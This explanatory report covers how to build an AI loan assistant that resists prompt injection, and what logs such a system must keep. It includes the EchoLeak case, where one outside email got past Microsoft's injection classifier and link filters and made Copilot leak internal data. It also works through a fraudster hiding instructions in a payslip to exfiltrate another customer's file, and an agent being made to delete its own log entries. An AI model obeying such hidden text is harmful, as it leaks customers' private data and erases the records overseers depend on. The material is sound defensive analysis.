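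Exceptions also accumulate when someone opens a connection for a weekend migration, or gives a supplier access for a trial, and nobody removes it afterwards. The Salesloft attackers also breached SpyCloud, which was no longer a Salesloft customer. Trend Micro concludes that nobody had properly deactivated SpyCloud's token when the contract ended. In the 60-component example, if forgotten exceptions raised the chance of reaching each of the other compartments from 0.1 to 0.3, the expected loss would rise from 15 to 25 components, even without a shared password.

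For AI tools from outside suppliers, ANSSI recommends reviewing access rights as soon as the organisation activates the tool and then regularly, for example every month, because updates can change what the tool can reach. The bank could also give every exception an expiry date, so that forgotten connections close automatically. Anyone who still needed an expired connection would complain when it stopped working.

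## How can an AI agent be built so that hostile text cannot direct its actions?

Compartments in the bank's network do not help when hostile text makes the loan assistant misuse its own legitimate access. Some designers therefore assume that hostile text will sometimes fool the model, and build the agent so that a fooled model can do little harm. The strongest of these designs give guarantees that hold no matter how an attacker words the text. These guarantees cover only some kinds of harm, and an agent built this way usually completes fewer tasks.

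### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

The software developer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. Removing any one of the three makes a leak much less likely. For example, an agent that reads strangers' documents and sends email cannot leak private data if it has no access to any.

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using an employee's email and files, had all three. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how researchers at Aim Security showed that one email from outside an organisation could make Copilot leak internal data. The attack worked without the employee clicking on anything, if Copilot retrieved the email while answering a later question from the employee.

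The attack crossed two boundaries. First, an outsider's text entered the same context as the employee's confidential files, and the model followed it as an instruction. Second, data from those files ended up in Copilot's answer in a form that made the employee's software contact an outside server. Microsoft had a classifier to detect injections, a filter for external links and a list of approved sites, but the attack got past all three.

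Aim Security reported the problem in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install, and published an advisory on 11 June. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used the attack against real victims. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now removes some links and images from outside messages, and Microsoft reportedly added options to keep such messages out of certain contexts. Using those options restores the boundary more fully but makes Copilot less useful for summarising email from customers.

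### Asking a person first

The simplest safeguard is to have a person approve every sensitive action. If the loan assistant proposes to send a customer's file to a stranger, a clerk can refuse. This requires no change to the model, and many commercial agents already work this way.

People get tired of approving things, though. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from Anthropic showing that users of its coding agent approve about 93% of requests and pay less attention as the requests accumulate. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate is not a problem in itself, but a clerk who has approved 200 emails this week may well approve the next one without reading it. The request may also leave out what the clerk needs to know. A user who sees only the agent's proposed command may not realise that it will send a confidential document to someone else's server.

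Another option is to have people approve data instead of actions. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email containing a to-do list with ten items. If the user vouches for the email once, the agent can do all ten tasks without asking again. This would be risky for payslips, because a clerk would unknowingly vouch for any white text on a white page. The bank would have to show the clerk the text the model receives.

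### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns Willison's idea into a design rule. In any one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties: it processes untrusted input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change something or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should act only under supervision, such as human approval. The loan assistant has all three, so the bank would have to remove one.

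| Property removed | How the loan assistant could work | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | It sees only the bank's records and figures that clerks type in | Clerks have to read every payslip |
| Private data | It reads payslips but cannot open customer records | It cannot check an applicant's history |
| Actions and outside contact | It drafts decisions, and clerks approve and send them | Clerks may approve without reading |

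The third arrangement is probably the most practical for a bank. Meta also allows an agent to switch between arrangements during a session, as long as an attack cannot get from untrusted input through private data to an outside effect. For example, an agent could search the internet, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

The rule is easy to explain and to check on paper, but it works only if the designers find every way data can leave the system. EchoLeak worked because Copilot could send data by displaying an answer. A designer might reasonably have thought that Copilot lacked the third property, because it could not send email on its own. The rule also does not prevent less serious harm, as Meta acknowledges. For example, an assistant that can only draft decisions may still draft a wrong one because of something in a payslip.

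### Two models, one of which can act

Willison proposed a stronger separation in 2023, now known as the dual-LLM pattern. One language model, the planner, receives the user's request and can use tools, but is never given untrusted text. A second, quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. The software stores the quarantined model's answers in named variables, so the planner can pass the variable "income" to a tool without receiving its contents.

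Hidden instructions in a payslip therefore reach only a model that cannot act on them. But some tasks require the planner to know what a document contains. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, call these data-dependent tasks, such as checking three emails for a meeting request and creating a calendar event if there is one. The quarantined model can return only a yes or no, which gives an attacker very little room to insert an instruction. The attacker can still cause a wrong answer but cannot add a step.

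The pattern leaves another gap. Suppose the planner decides to email the applicant at the address given in the documents. It never reads those documents, so nobody has hijacked it, but the quarantined model may have put a fraudster's address in the variable. The email would then go to the wrong person even though the plan is what the bank intended.

### CaMeL: a fixed program and labelled data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), closes much of that gap. The planner writes its plan as a short program. A separate interpreter, which is ordinary software rather than a language model, runs the program, labels every piece of data and checks the labels before each tool call. A conventional sandbox restricts what a program can reach, but *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that once a sandbox permits email, an injected instruction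 can still send sensitive data in a plausible message, whereas CaMeL can allow or block each message based on where its contents came from.

Labels in such systems usually record two things. The first is integrity, or whether the data comes from a trusted source. Anything that the system derives from both trusted and untrusted data counts as untrusted. The second is confidentiality, which can take the form of a list of permitted readers. If z comes from x and y, then

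readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

so only people who may read both sources may read the result. If the customer, a clerk and an auditor may read a customer's record, but only the clerk and the auditor may read the bank's fraud notes, then a letter that draws on both is only for the clerk and the auditor.

Costa and colleagues combine these labels into policies that would suit the bank's email tool. The tool may send a message if the decision to send it and the address both come only from trusted sources. Otherwise, it may send the message only if every recipient is allowed to read everything in it.

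Suppose a fraudster applies for a loan in the name of a real customer. He hides text in his payslip instructing the assistant to email him another customer's file and to treat his address as the applicant's. A clerk asks the assistant to process the application and to write to the contact address in the documents. Before anything opens the payslip, the planner writes a program with five steps.

| Step | Result | Label |
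|---|---|---|
| Open the payslip | The full text, including the hidden lines | Untrusted |
| Have the quarantined model extract the income and the contact address | A number and the fraudster's address | Untrusted |
| Fetch the named customer's record | Account details and repayment history | Trusted, for the customer and bank staff only |
| Score the application and draft a letter | A letter that contains account details | Untrusted, for the customer and bank staff only |
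| Email the letter to the contact address | Blocked | The address is untrusted, and its owner is not a permitted reader |

The first hidden instruction fails because no step in the program fetches another customer's file, and the quarantined model cannot add such a step. The second partly succeeds because the quarantined model extracts the wrong address, but the label then stops the email, and the interpreter can refer the case to a clerk. If the clerk had asked the assistant to use the address in the bank's records, the letter would have gone to the real customer, who would at least have learned that someone had applied in their name.

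None of this depends on recognising the hidden text as an attack, because the address will still come from a payslip however the fraudster words the text.

### How many tasks does CaMeL still solve?

Researchers usually test these designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in four simulated settings: office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. In the current version of their paper, Debenedetti and colleagues report that CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for an undefended system.

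Other researchers have measured a much larger loss. *AgentSys* (2026), which presents a competing design, reports that the small model GPT-4o-mini solved 30.0% of tasks with CaMeL and 63.5% without a defence. In the same tests, CaMeL reduced the attack success rate from 30.7% to zero. Part of the difference probably comes from the model, because planning without seeing the data is harder than reading each document and then deciding what to do. Developers of a rival system also have less reason to get the best out of CaMeL. A bank should therefore test CaMeL on its own applications, with the model it intends to use.

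Kolluri and colleagues argue that these comparisons are unfair to secure designs. An undefended agent is scored as if it could take any action unsupervised, but a company would normally require a person to approve its sensitive actions. A system that tracks labels needs approval only when it cannot show that an action complies with the policy. In their view, a fair comparison includes how many approvals each agent needs.

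### FIDES and the choice to look

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built a similar system called FIDES, which also hides untrusted data in variables and checks labels before each action. Unlike CaMeL's planner, the FIDES planner can open a variable and read its contents. From then on, FIDES treats the planner's whole context as untrusted and blocks many consequential actions. The loan assistant could read an unusual letter from an applicant to work out what it was about, but afterwards it could not change the applicant's account without help.

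The researchers tested FIDES with GPT-4o and compared it with an ordinary agent, both with and without label checks. The table shows the percentage of tasks that each completed when nobody was attacking.

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
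| FIDES with label checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Adding checks to an ordinary agent makes it much less useful, because once it reads an untrusted document, everything it does afterwards counts as untrusted. Hiding the untrusted data in variables recovers part of the loss in every setting except travel, where GPT-4o often used the variables badly. With the stronger reasoning model o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

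The checks matter for security too. After the researchers removed cases that the benchmark had scored incorrectly, 152 injections succeeded against the ordinary agent without checks and 21 against FIDES without checks. With checks on, none succeeded against either. So hiding untrusted text stops most attacks, but a planner that is allowed to read it and then act without checks can still be hijacked.

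Performance on banking tasks suffered partly because about 44% of them depended on what a document contained. Many required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy is supposed to prevent. A loan assistant's performance may suffer less because it follows much the same steps for every applicant, so the planner rarely needs to devise new ones.

### Newer tests and a secure command line

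In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ten defences against injections that a language model rewrote over six rounds, given only each version's success rate. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it also reduced ordinary task completion the most on four of the five models. ROPE, a newer system that also tracks where data came from, reduced task completion by at most seven percentage points. Some of the *AutoDojo* researchers also developed ROPE, so independent tests would be useful.

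Ma and colleagues also found that attacks succeed more often when the user's request is vague. Without a defence, attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 87.5% of the time when the user left the choice of action to a document, for example by asking the agent to do everything on an online to-do list. They succeeded at most 63.9% of the time when the user named the action. A clerk should therefore ask the assistant to check an applicant's income, and should never ask it to do whatever the applicant's letter requests.

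CaMeL is hard to transfer to agents that use a command line, where a single command can start other programs and access hundreds of files. *INFUSE* (2026) tested five models with a CaMeL-style control adapted for the command line and found no clear reduction in successful attacks. This result applies only to that adaptation, but a bank should be wary of relying on a product that a supplier calls "CaMeL-style" before testing it.

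Flowsh, which Kim and colleagues published in November, runs each shell command in a sandbox instead of trying to predict its effects. It notes which files and websites the command reads and updates the labels accordingly. Changes to files stay in a temporary layer until the system has checked them, and if a user has to decide, they can see what the command changed. Flowsh checks network requests before sending them, because nobody can take back data once a server has received it. It also stores labels with the files, so untrusted text stays untrusted when the agent saves it and reopens it later.

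In office-type work, Flowsh needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed task than a permissive sandbox that asked for approval whenever it could not guarantee safety. On a benchmark of command-line tasks, it needed 22.5 times fewer. Its completion rates were 7.9 and 9.7 percentage points lower, respectively. In a separate test without any human approval, none of 19 attack cases succeeded, even when the attacker could dictate everything the model wrote after the injection. This is a much harder test than a list of known attacks, although 19 cases cannot cover every mistake in the software.

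Mathematical proof can cover more cases, at least in a simplified model of an agent. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof about a simple rule: when an agent first reads untrusted text, it permanently loses the tools that an injection could misuse. The proof covers injections that trigger a single tool call on a schedule fixed in advance. It does not cover an untrusted planner, a tool whose reply depends on the agent's request, or a model that uses a secret to determine when it obeys. For the loan assistant, the rule would mean sending any email from a separate session that had never opened the payslip.

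### False facts, side channels and careless approval

A label shows where a statement came from, but not whether it is true. If the payslip states a monthly income of €9,000 and the applicant earns €3,000, the quarantined model will extract €9,000 and the scoring model will use it. Costa and colleagues give a similar example, in which an email causes the quarantined model to produce an empty summary. A stricter policy could forbid untrusted data from influencing any decision, but a bank could not then use payslips in lending. The bank would do better to compare the stated income with salary payments into the applicant's account.

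Data can also leak through side channels, which are effects that reveal information without containing it. For example, an assistant's program might contact an outside address-checking service once for each late payment in a customer's history. No request mentions the payments, but the service can work out how many there were by counting the requests. The guarantee defined by Costa and colleagues would not prevent this, because it covers only explicit flows, in which the data itself moves. Errors can leak information too. If a program stops only when a customer has an unpaid debt, anyone who sees it stop can infer the debt. *Operationalizing CaMeL* criticises CaMeL's use of a restricted form of Python partly for this reason, and recommends a purpose-built language that is easier to analyse.

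Even the strongest designs refer blocked actions to a person, so human approval remains a weakness. Flowsh always asks someone before an unsafe action takes effect, but that person may still approve it. Fewer requests should leave more time for each one. However, Kolluri and colleagues counted approvals on the assumption that people would say yes to the actions in successful tasks, and did not measure how often people catch a bad one.

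The designs also rely on the bank to decide correctly what to trust. If an insider edits the lending rules in the retrieval store, the system will treat the false rule as trusted. Costa and colleagues mention that a system might upgrade a document to trusted after an injection detector has passed it, but they warn against relying too much on such detectors. Adaptive attackers can often beat detectors, so upgrading documents this way could undo much of the guarantee. FIDES and Prudentia, the newer agent from Kolluri and colleagues, also assume a trustworthy planner, so they would not protect against a backdoor in the planner's model.

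### The Franco-German principles

Official guidance has begun to adopt the same approach. In August 2025, ANSSI and its German counterpart, the BSI, published joint design principles for systems that use large language models. The principles extend zero trust from the network to the model's output. ANSSI's web page summarising them, *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust* (2026), highlights limits on access rights, transparent decision-making and human supervision of critical decisions.

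The catalogue entry for *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust*, from the Colombian university Uniandes, lists six principles: authentication and authorisation, restrictions on input and output, sandboxing, monitoring and control, threat intelligence, and awareness. They are voluntary and do not prescribe particular technologies. A bank could therefore follow them using CaMeL, the Rule of Two, or a clerk who approves every email, although these offer very different protection.

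The agencies are cautious about what the principles can achieve. In *Internationale Kooperationen bei KI zur Bewältigung gemeinsamer Aufgaben* (2025), BSI official Kühn summarised them as a warning that blind trust in a model's output is dangerous and that fully autonomous operation without human oversight is not advisable. Privacy Daily's *French, German Watchdogs Issue Zero-Trust Guidance for LLM Design* (2025) quotes the document's warning that "residual risks may remain" even if an organisation follows every principle. The Decoder's *Germany's cybersecurity agency issues new guidelines to protect LLMs from persistent threats* reports that the BSI, in a separate guide to attacks that hide instructions in content, wrote that there is currently "no single bullet proof solution".

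## What must an AI system record, and for how long?

If an attack gets past the loan assistant's defences, the bank needs a record of what the assistant did. EU law will require high-risk systems to make such a record automatically, and will require the companies that build and use them to keep it for at least six months. The law lists what the record must contain only for remote biometric identification, and the standards that should specify this for other systems are unfinished. A detailed record helps investigators, but it also holds more personal data, which other EU rules restrict.

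### Three purposes and one short list

Article 12 of the EU AI Act, which will apply to credit scoring from December 2027, requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for" the automatic recording of events over their lifetime. The provider must build this logging capability, while other articles determine who keeps the logs.

The logs must record events relevant to three purposes. The first is to identify when the system may present a risk, or when someone has changed it so much that it may no longer meet the law's requirements. For the loan assistant, such events could include a sudden rise in approvals for one broker's customers or a change of underlying model. The second is to help the provider monitor the system after release. The third is to help the deployer monitor its daily operation, for instance by showing how often clerks overrule it.

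The purposes of logging do not include helping a rejected applicant find out what happened. Logs kept for those purposes will often help her anyway, but a provider could argue that it is enough to record approval rates and version changes, with little detail on individual decisions.

The European Commission's *Article 12* is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as cameras that match faces in a crowd against a watchlist. The logs must show when each use started and ended, which reference database the system searched, the input data that led to a match, and who verified the result. If a camera compares 10,000 faces and reports three matches, the log must contain those three images but need not contain the other 9,997. Leaving the others out protects the privacy of most passers-by, and an investigator can still examine a false match. But if the system failed to recognise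 someone on the watchlist, there may be no image to examine.

### Six months, for the logs a company controls

Article 19, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires providers to keep logs for a period appropriate to the system's intended purpose, and for at least six months. Other EU or national law, particularly on data protection, can set a different period. Article 26(6) places the same duty on deployers, so a bank that builds and uses its own assistant must comply with both articles.

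Both articles cover only logs under the company's control. If the bank rents its language model, the supplier may hold records that the bank never sees, such as which software version processed a request. The supplier is usually not the provider of the high-risk system, so Article 19 does not require it to keep those records. The bank would have to negotiate this in its contract with the supplier.

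Financial institutions must keep the logs as part of the documentation that financial services law already requires. That law may require longer retention, but its categories do not always match what an AI system logs. EU anti-money-laundering rules, for example, require banks to keep identity documents and transaction records for five years after a customer leaves. It is unclear whether a record of the lending rules the assistant looked up would count as either.

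None of these articles mentions tampering. Article 15(5) protects systems against attempts to alter their "use, outputs or performance", but an intruder who deletes log entries arguably alters none of these. Detailed rules under the Digital Operational Resilience Act require banks to protect log information against tampering and deletion, but a recruitment firm that uses AI to rank job applicants usually has no such sector rule.

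### What the draft standards add

Two standards are meant to make Article 12 more concrete. ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, provides a general model of logging for international use. The European draft prEN 18229-1 builds on it and adds what the AI Act needs. Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that this division is deliberate. The international committee does the technical work, and the European standard refers to that work and contains the annex that links it to the law.

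Neither standard was finished when Smith wrote in June. The international standard had reached its final draft, and the enquiry on prEN 18229-1 had begun on 28 May. Both were still under development in October, according to the European Parliament. prEN 18229-1 is due to be published on 30 May 2027, about six months before the duties start for stand-alone systems. It also relies on a risk-management standard that is still a draft.

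The version of prEN 18229-1 that DIN and other national bodies received for comment defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct "a sufficient account of how the system was functioning" from the automatic logs. The account is sufficient if an authority or the provider can verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. This requires less than explaining a particular decision. The bank could show that the approved version of its assistant was running and processing loan applications, as intended, but not why it rejected a particular applicant.

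The draft also links some duties to the kind of harm a system could cause. If the provider has identified any hazardous situation that would cause irreversible harm, it must keep the logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. "Harm" includes interference with fundamental rights, even if the person affected never notices, so a discriminatory loan rejection would count. It is debatable whether that harm is irreversible, since the bank can offer the loan later, but by then the applicant may have lost the house she wanted to buy.

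The draft's definition of an event also includes an expected change that does not happen. If the bank's injection detector failed to scan a payslip, that could belong in the log. A crashed detector cannot record its own failure, so another component would have to detect it.

prEN 18229-1 has a clause on log protection, life-cycle coverage and privacy. This clause and the rules on storage and retention together fit on one page, so the clause probably does not prescribe a particular technique for protecting logs from tampering.

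The international draft, which CEN and CENELEC put out for comment in November 2025, describes integrity checking as a way to ensure that log data is accurate, complete and untampered, but lists it among the processes that logging "can" include. Its firm requirements are more general. Organisations must identify what integrity and confidentiality protection they need, and protect the information with the different purposes of logging in mind. A company could therefore follow that clause and still have weak protection.

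The same draft requires the provider to document what happens if the log runs out of space. An attacker could fill the log with thousands of trivial requests. If the assistant continues without logging, the attacker's next action goes unrecorded, but if it stops, the attacker has shut down the service. The bank might let the assistant keep drafting decisions but block it from sending emails until logging works again.

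According to *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German engineering association VDE, the international draft has three kinds of trigger for logging: normal operation, automated monitoring and human intervention. For errors, the log should include what failed, any retries and how the system recovered.

### What the clerk typed and what the model received

ANSSI gives more practical advice in recommendation R29 of its guidance on generative AI. It advises organisations to log the user's query, any processing of that query before it reaches the model, calls to plugins and additional data, what the output filters did, and the response. It also wants them to distinguish clearly between what the user asked and what the system sent to the model.

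When a clerk types "Process application 4471" into the loan assistant, the model also receives the bank's standing instructions, several pages of lending rules, and the text of the applicant's payslip, including any instruction hidden in white text on the white page. If the log contained only the clerk's request, the assistant's next action would look inexplicable. Logging only the full input would capture the hidden instruction but might not show which parts came from the clerk.

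R29 is voluntary, and it covers the sequence of processing but not every setting and software version that an exact replay needs.

### A sample entry

Suppose a hidden line in the payslip makes the assistant try to email another customer's file to the fraudster, and the mail tool blocks the attempt. The log entry for that action might look like this.

| Field | Example | Why the bank needs it |
|---|---|---|
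| Time | 14 March 2028, 10:42:07.318 UTC | To match the action with events on other machines |
| Run and step | Application 4471, run 2, step 5 | To connect it with the earlier steps, even if two clocks disagree |
| Source | Mail tool, called from the assistant's account | To see which component acted and whose permissions it used |
| Event | Email requested | To find every email the assistant tried to send |
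| Versions | Version numbers of the model, mail tool and system prompt | To check that this was the system the bank had approved |
| User's request | Clerk 382: "Process application 4471" | To see that the clerk did not ask for this email |
| Model's input | Location and hash of the full text | To find the hidden line |
| Arguments | The recipient's address, with customer file 90215 attached | To see whose data was at risk and where it would have gone |
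| Outcome | Blocked, because the recipient may not read the file | To tell an attempt from a leak |
| Severity | High | To make sure that someone looks at it |

The international draft lists the time, source, event, severity and "payload", or main content, among the usual components of a log entry. The separate fields for the request and the model's input follow R29. Recording blocked attempts is important because a fraudster who fails once may try again with different wording.

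The mail tool should write this entry, not the language model. A model that has followed a hidden instruction to send a file might also follow one to describe the email as a routine confirmation. The tool is ordinary software that records the address and attachment it received.

If a clerk reviews the blocked email nine minutes later, the clerk's decision should go into a new entry, because staff who can reopen old entries to complete them can also change them.

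### What an automated car records

Rules for automated vehicles are more specific about what triggers a record. UN Regulation No. 157, in force since January 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane and control its speed without the driver's constant attention. Each car must have a data storage system for automated driving, which makes an entry when one of a list of events occurs. They include:

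- the driver or the system switching automated driving on or off
- the system asking the driver to take over
- the start or end of an emergency manoeuvre
- the car stopping itself because the driver has not responded
- a detected collision or a severe failure

Each entry gives the type of event, the reason where relevant, the date, and the time to within a second. The software version in use must also be identifiable. Investigators can often use these entries to establish whether the driver or the system was in control, which is usually the main question after a crash. The entries are much less useful for explaining why the system braked late, because the regulation does not require the car to store its camera images.

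A second device, the event data recorder, records the crash itself. Under UN Regulation No. 160, it saves data when the car's speed changes by more than 8 km/h within 0.15 seconds, or when an airbag fires. The data includes the car's speed over the previous five seconds. The regulation excludes the driver's identity, the location, and the date and time of the crash. The recorder therefore holds very little personal data, but investigators need other evidence to link the data to a particular accident.

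Regulation No. 157 also requires that the data be protected against manipulation, such as deletion, and survive a severe crash. Article 12 of the AI Act contains neither requirement, and it does not apply directly to cars. But the automated-driving recorder has no six-month minimum like Article 19's, and it overwrites the oldest entries when its memory is full.

A similar list for lending could require an entry whenever an assistant opens a customer's file, sends something outside the bank, hands a case to a clerk, or has its decision overruled. Regulators could write the list for cars because they knew what crash investigators would ask. They know less about how AI agents will fail in banks, so a closed list would probably miss something. The international draft notes that developers cannot fully know what is important to log until a system is running.

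### Investigators' needs and applicants' privacy

Storage space is a minor obstacle to fuller logs. If the assistant handles 10,000 applications a month, with 20 actions each, and the full text behind each action takes up 50 kilobytes, the logs grow by 10 gigabytes a month. Ten years of logs would take up 1.2 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

The greater obstacle is that the text contains salaries, addresses, family circumstances and sometimes illnesses. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the bank may keep only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose, and only for as long as it needs it. ANSSI adds a warning to R29 that user logs must comply with these rules, particularly on retention periods. Each way of protecting applicants makes some investigations harder.

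| Measure | Example | What an investigator may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Minimisation | Store the stated income instead of the whole payslip | The hidden text |
| Pseudonymisation | Replace names and customer numbers with codes | Time, and links to other records if someone loses the key |
| Access control | Require two managers to approve access to full texts | Time |
| Deletion | Erase full texts after a year | Everything in them |

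Minimisation is risky because the bank has to decide what matters before anything has gone wrong. One compromise is to keep the full text of a random 5% of applications. If a fault affects 100 applicants, the chance that the bank has kept at least one of their texts is 1 − 0.95<sup>100</sup>, or about 99.4%. But for an attack on a single application, the chance is only 5%. The bank could also keep the full text of every case that triggers an alert, although this would not help with an attack that nobody noticed.

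Pseudonymising customer numbers takes more than an ordinary hash. If the bank replaces each ten-digit number with its hash, anyone who steals the log can hash all ten billion possible numbers on a graphics processor, probably within seconds, and look up the matches. The bank should use a keyed hash, which nobody can compute without a secret key, and store the key separately from the log. The log is still personal data when the bank holds it, because the bank can link the hashes back to its customers.

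Names and other identifying details also appear in the text. A payslip from the only dentist in a village can identify someone even after the bank removes her name. Software that removes these details may also remove the hidden instruction, so the bank should run it on a copy for routine use and keep the original under stricter control.

Access control hinders an investigation the least, because the evidence still exists. It also protects the bank, since logs with full inputs are attractive to thieves. Unless the bank removes them, tool responses in an assistant's log can contain passwords and access keys, which the Salesloft attackers were looking for. According to VDE, the international draft allows outsiders access only if they have permission and can guarantee secure storage and later deletion. An outside expert helping an applicant challenge a decision might struggle to meet those conditions.

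Deletion cannot be undone, but the sample entry reduces the loss by keeping the full text separately, so the bank can delete the text and keep the entry. If the applicant still has the original payslip file and the bank kept a hash of it, an investigator can confirm that it is the file the assistant read, though a fraudster is unlikely to provide it.

The GDPR's right to erasure does not apply where the law requires the bank to keep the data, or where someone needs it for a legal claim. An applicant can also ask the bank to preserve data that she needs for her own claim, but she must ask before the bank deletes it.

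### Is six months enough?

Keeping logs for six months is probably enough for harm that people notice quickly, such as an email sent to the wrong customer, but too short for much of what can go wrong in lending. A fraudster who gets a loan with an altered payslip may make the first six repayments to avoid suspicion. The bank might first ask questions in month eight, when it could already have lawfully deleted the log, unless financial law required it to keep the log longer. If an insider poisoned the scoring model, the bank may need a year or more of defaults to see that the model's predictions were wrong.

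Discrimination can take even longer to discover. A rejected applicant sees only her own result, so she may not suspect unfair treatment until a newspaper reports a pattern two years later. Article 86 of the AI Act will give her a right to an explanation of the assistant's role in the decision, but the bank can explain very little if it no longer has the record.

Intruders may also wait before acting. The Salesloft attackers got in about five months before the thefts came to light, so logs kept for six months would only just have covered the start of the intrusion. If discovery had taken another month, investigators could have lost the first entries.

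Other EU rules set much longer periods. Article 18 of the AI Act requires providers to keep a system's technical documentation for ten years after its release. The EU's new product liability rules cover software and apply to products released after 9 December 2026. They generally give an injured person three years to sue after discovering the damage, up to ten years after the product's release. They cover damage such as injury and destroyed property, so they wouldn't help a rejected borrower, but a patient might need an AI medical device's logs years after a wrong diagnosis.

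The requirement in prEN 18229-1 to keep logs until someone can identify the harm is more sensible than a fixed period, but the bank has to estimate how long that will take. It could keep short entries like the sample until the loan has ended and the customer can no longer sue, and delete most full texts after a year or two. An investigator in year five could then see that the assistant had tried to send file 90215 to a stranger, but could no longer read the line in the payslip that caused it.

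## How can a log show that it has been altered?

A log entry recording that the loan assistant tried to email file 90215 to a stranger is good evidence only if nobody has edited it since. Anyone who can write to an ordinary log file can usually also change its existing entries. Cryptography can make later changes visible with very little computation, but it cannot show that the log was complete or accurate in the first place. This is a serious limitation for AI agents whose own software writes the log.

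### Who might change it?

An intruder may want to erase the traces of a break-in. An insider, such as a branch manager who overruled the assistant to help a friend, may want to remove one entry. The bank may be tempted to rewrite its reasons after a rejected applicant sues. The agent can also be a threat if it can write to its own records, since a hidden instruction could make it delete an entry.

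The bank has controlled the log from the first entry, whereas the intruder usually arrives after the bank has written most of it.

### Storage that resists change

Tamper-resistant storage makes records hard to alter, while tamper-evident records reveal alterations. In *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, from the late 1990s, Schneier and Kelsey point out that no cryptographic method can stop someone from deleting a log. Preventing deletion requires write-once media, such as a recordable CD or a paper printout. They mention that Cliff Stoll, who tracked a hacker in the 1980s, attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose.

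A cheaper option is a separate log server. The assistant sends it each entry immediately, using an account that can add entries but not change them. An intruder who takes over the assistant then can't alter earlier entries, but the log server's administrator still can. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, considered it impractical to stop a dishonest party from altering records it holds, and aimed instead to guarantee that alterations would be detected.

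A bank needs both kinds of protection. Cryptography can reveal that an entry is missing, but only another copy can restore it.

### A chain of hashes

The simplest tamper-evident log is a hash chain. Each entry's hash covers the entry and the hash before it:

h<sub>i</sub> = H(h<sub>i−1</sub> ‖ e<sub>i</sub>)

Here e<sub>i</sub> is the i-th entry, H is the hash function, ‖ joins two pieces of data, and h<sub>0</sub> is a fixed starting value. Suppose an insider changes the customer number in the second of four entries. The hashes in the table are invented and shortened to four characters.

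| Original entry | Stored hash | Hash recomputed after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Clerk 382 starts application 4471 | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2. Assistant opens customer file 90215 | b940 | 2d6f |
| 3. Mail tool blocks an email | 05aa | e813 |
| 4. Clerk 382 reviews the case | f3d7 | 9b42 |

An auditor who recomputes the chain finds a mismatch at the second entry. If the insider replaces b940 with 2d6f, the mismatch moves to the third entry, because its hash depends on the second entry's hash. To hide the change, he has to replace every later hash too.

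Someone who controls the whole log can do this easily, because the formula is public and an ordinary computer can recalculate a million short entries in seconds. They can also cut off the end of the log, because the first two entries on their own still form a valid chain.

The end of a hash-chained log is a weak point even against a less skilled attacker. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested a chain in which each event stores only the hash of the previous one. They edited or deleted events at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events. The chain revealed the change at nine positions but not at the last event, because no later event stored its hash.

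### Keys that change after every entry

A secret key makes the hashes harder to recompute. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tested a keyed chain against five kinds of tampering, including deleting an entry, swapping two entries, and forging one entry and updating the next to match. The chain detected all 500 attempts, but the tests assumed that the attacker didn't have the key. The logging software needs the key to write the next entry, so an intruder who takes over the machine can probably find it.

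One solution is to change the key after every entry. Bellare and Yee studied this idea, called forward security, in *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography* (2001), the first version of which dates from 1998. In the design by Schneier and Kelsey, the logging machine first shares a secret key, A<sub>0</sub>, with a trusted computer. It uses the current key to compute a tag that authenticates the chain up to the new entry. It then calculates the next key and erases the old one:

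A<sub>j+1</sub> = H(A<sub>j</sub>)

An intruder who breaks in after entry 5,000 finds only key 5,001. He can calculate later keys but cannot reverse the hash function to recover earlier ones, so he cannot forge the earlier tags. If he deletes the last 200 entries, he cannot write replacements or a valid closing entry after entry 4,800. The trusted computer, which can calculate every key from A<sub>0</sub>, will detect the deletion when it next receives the log. The design also derives an encryption key for each entry, so the intruder cannot read old entries. But after the break-in, he can make the machine log whatever he wants.

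Anyone who can check such a log holds A<sub>0</sub> and could forge entries. Digital signatures avoid this, because the public key that checks a signature cannot create one. *Logcrypt* (Holt and Seamons, 2005) uses public-key cryptography to separate writing a forward-secure log from verifying it. But neither signatures nor evolving keys stop a dishonest bank from forging entries if it holds the signing key or secretly kept the old keys.

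### Giving the latest hash to an outsider

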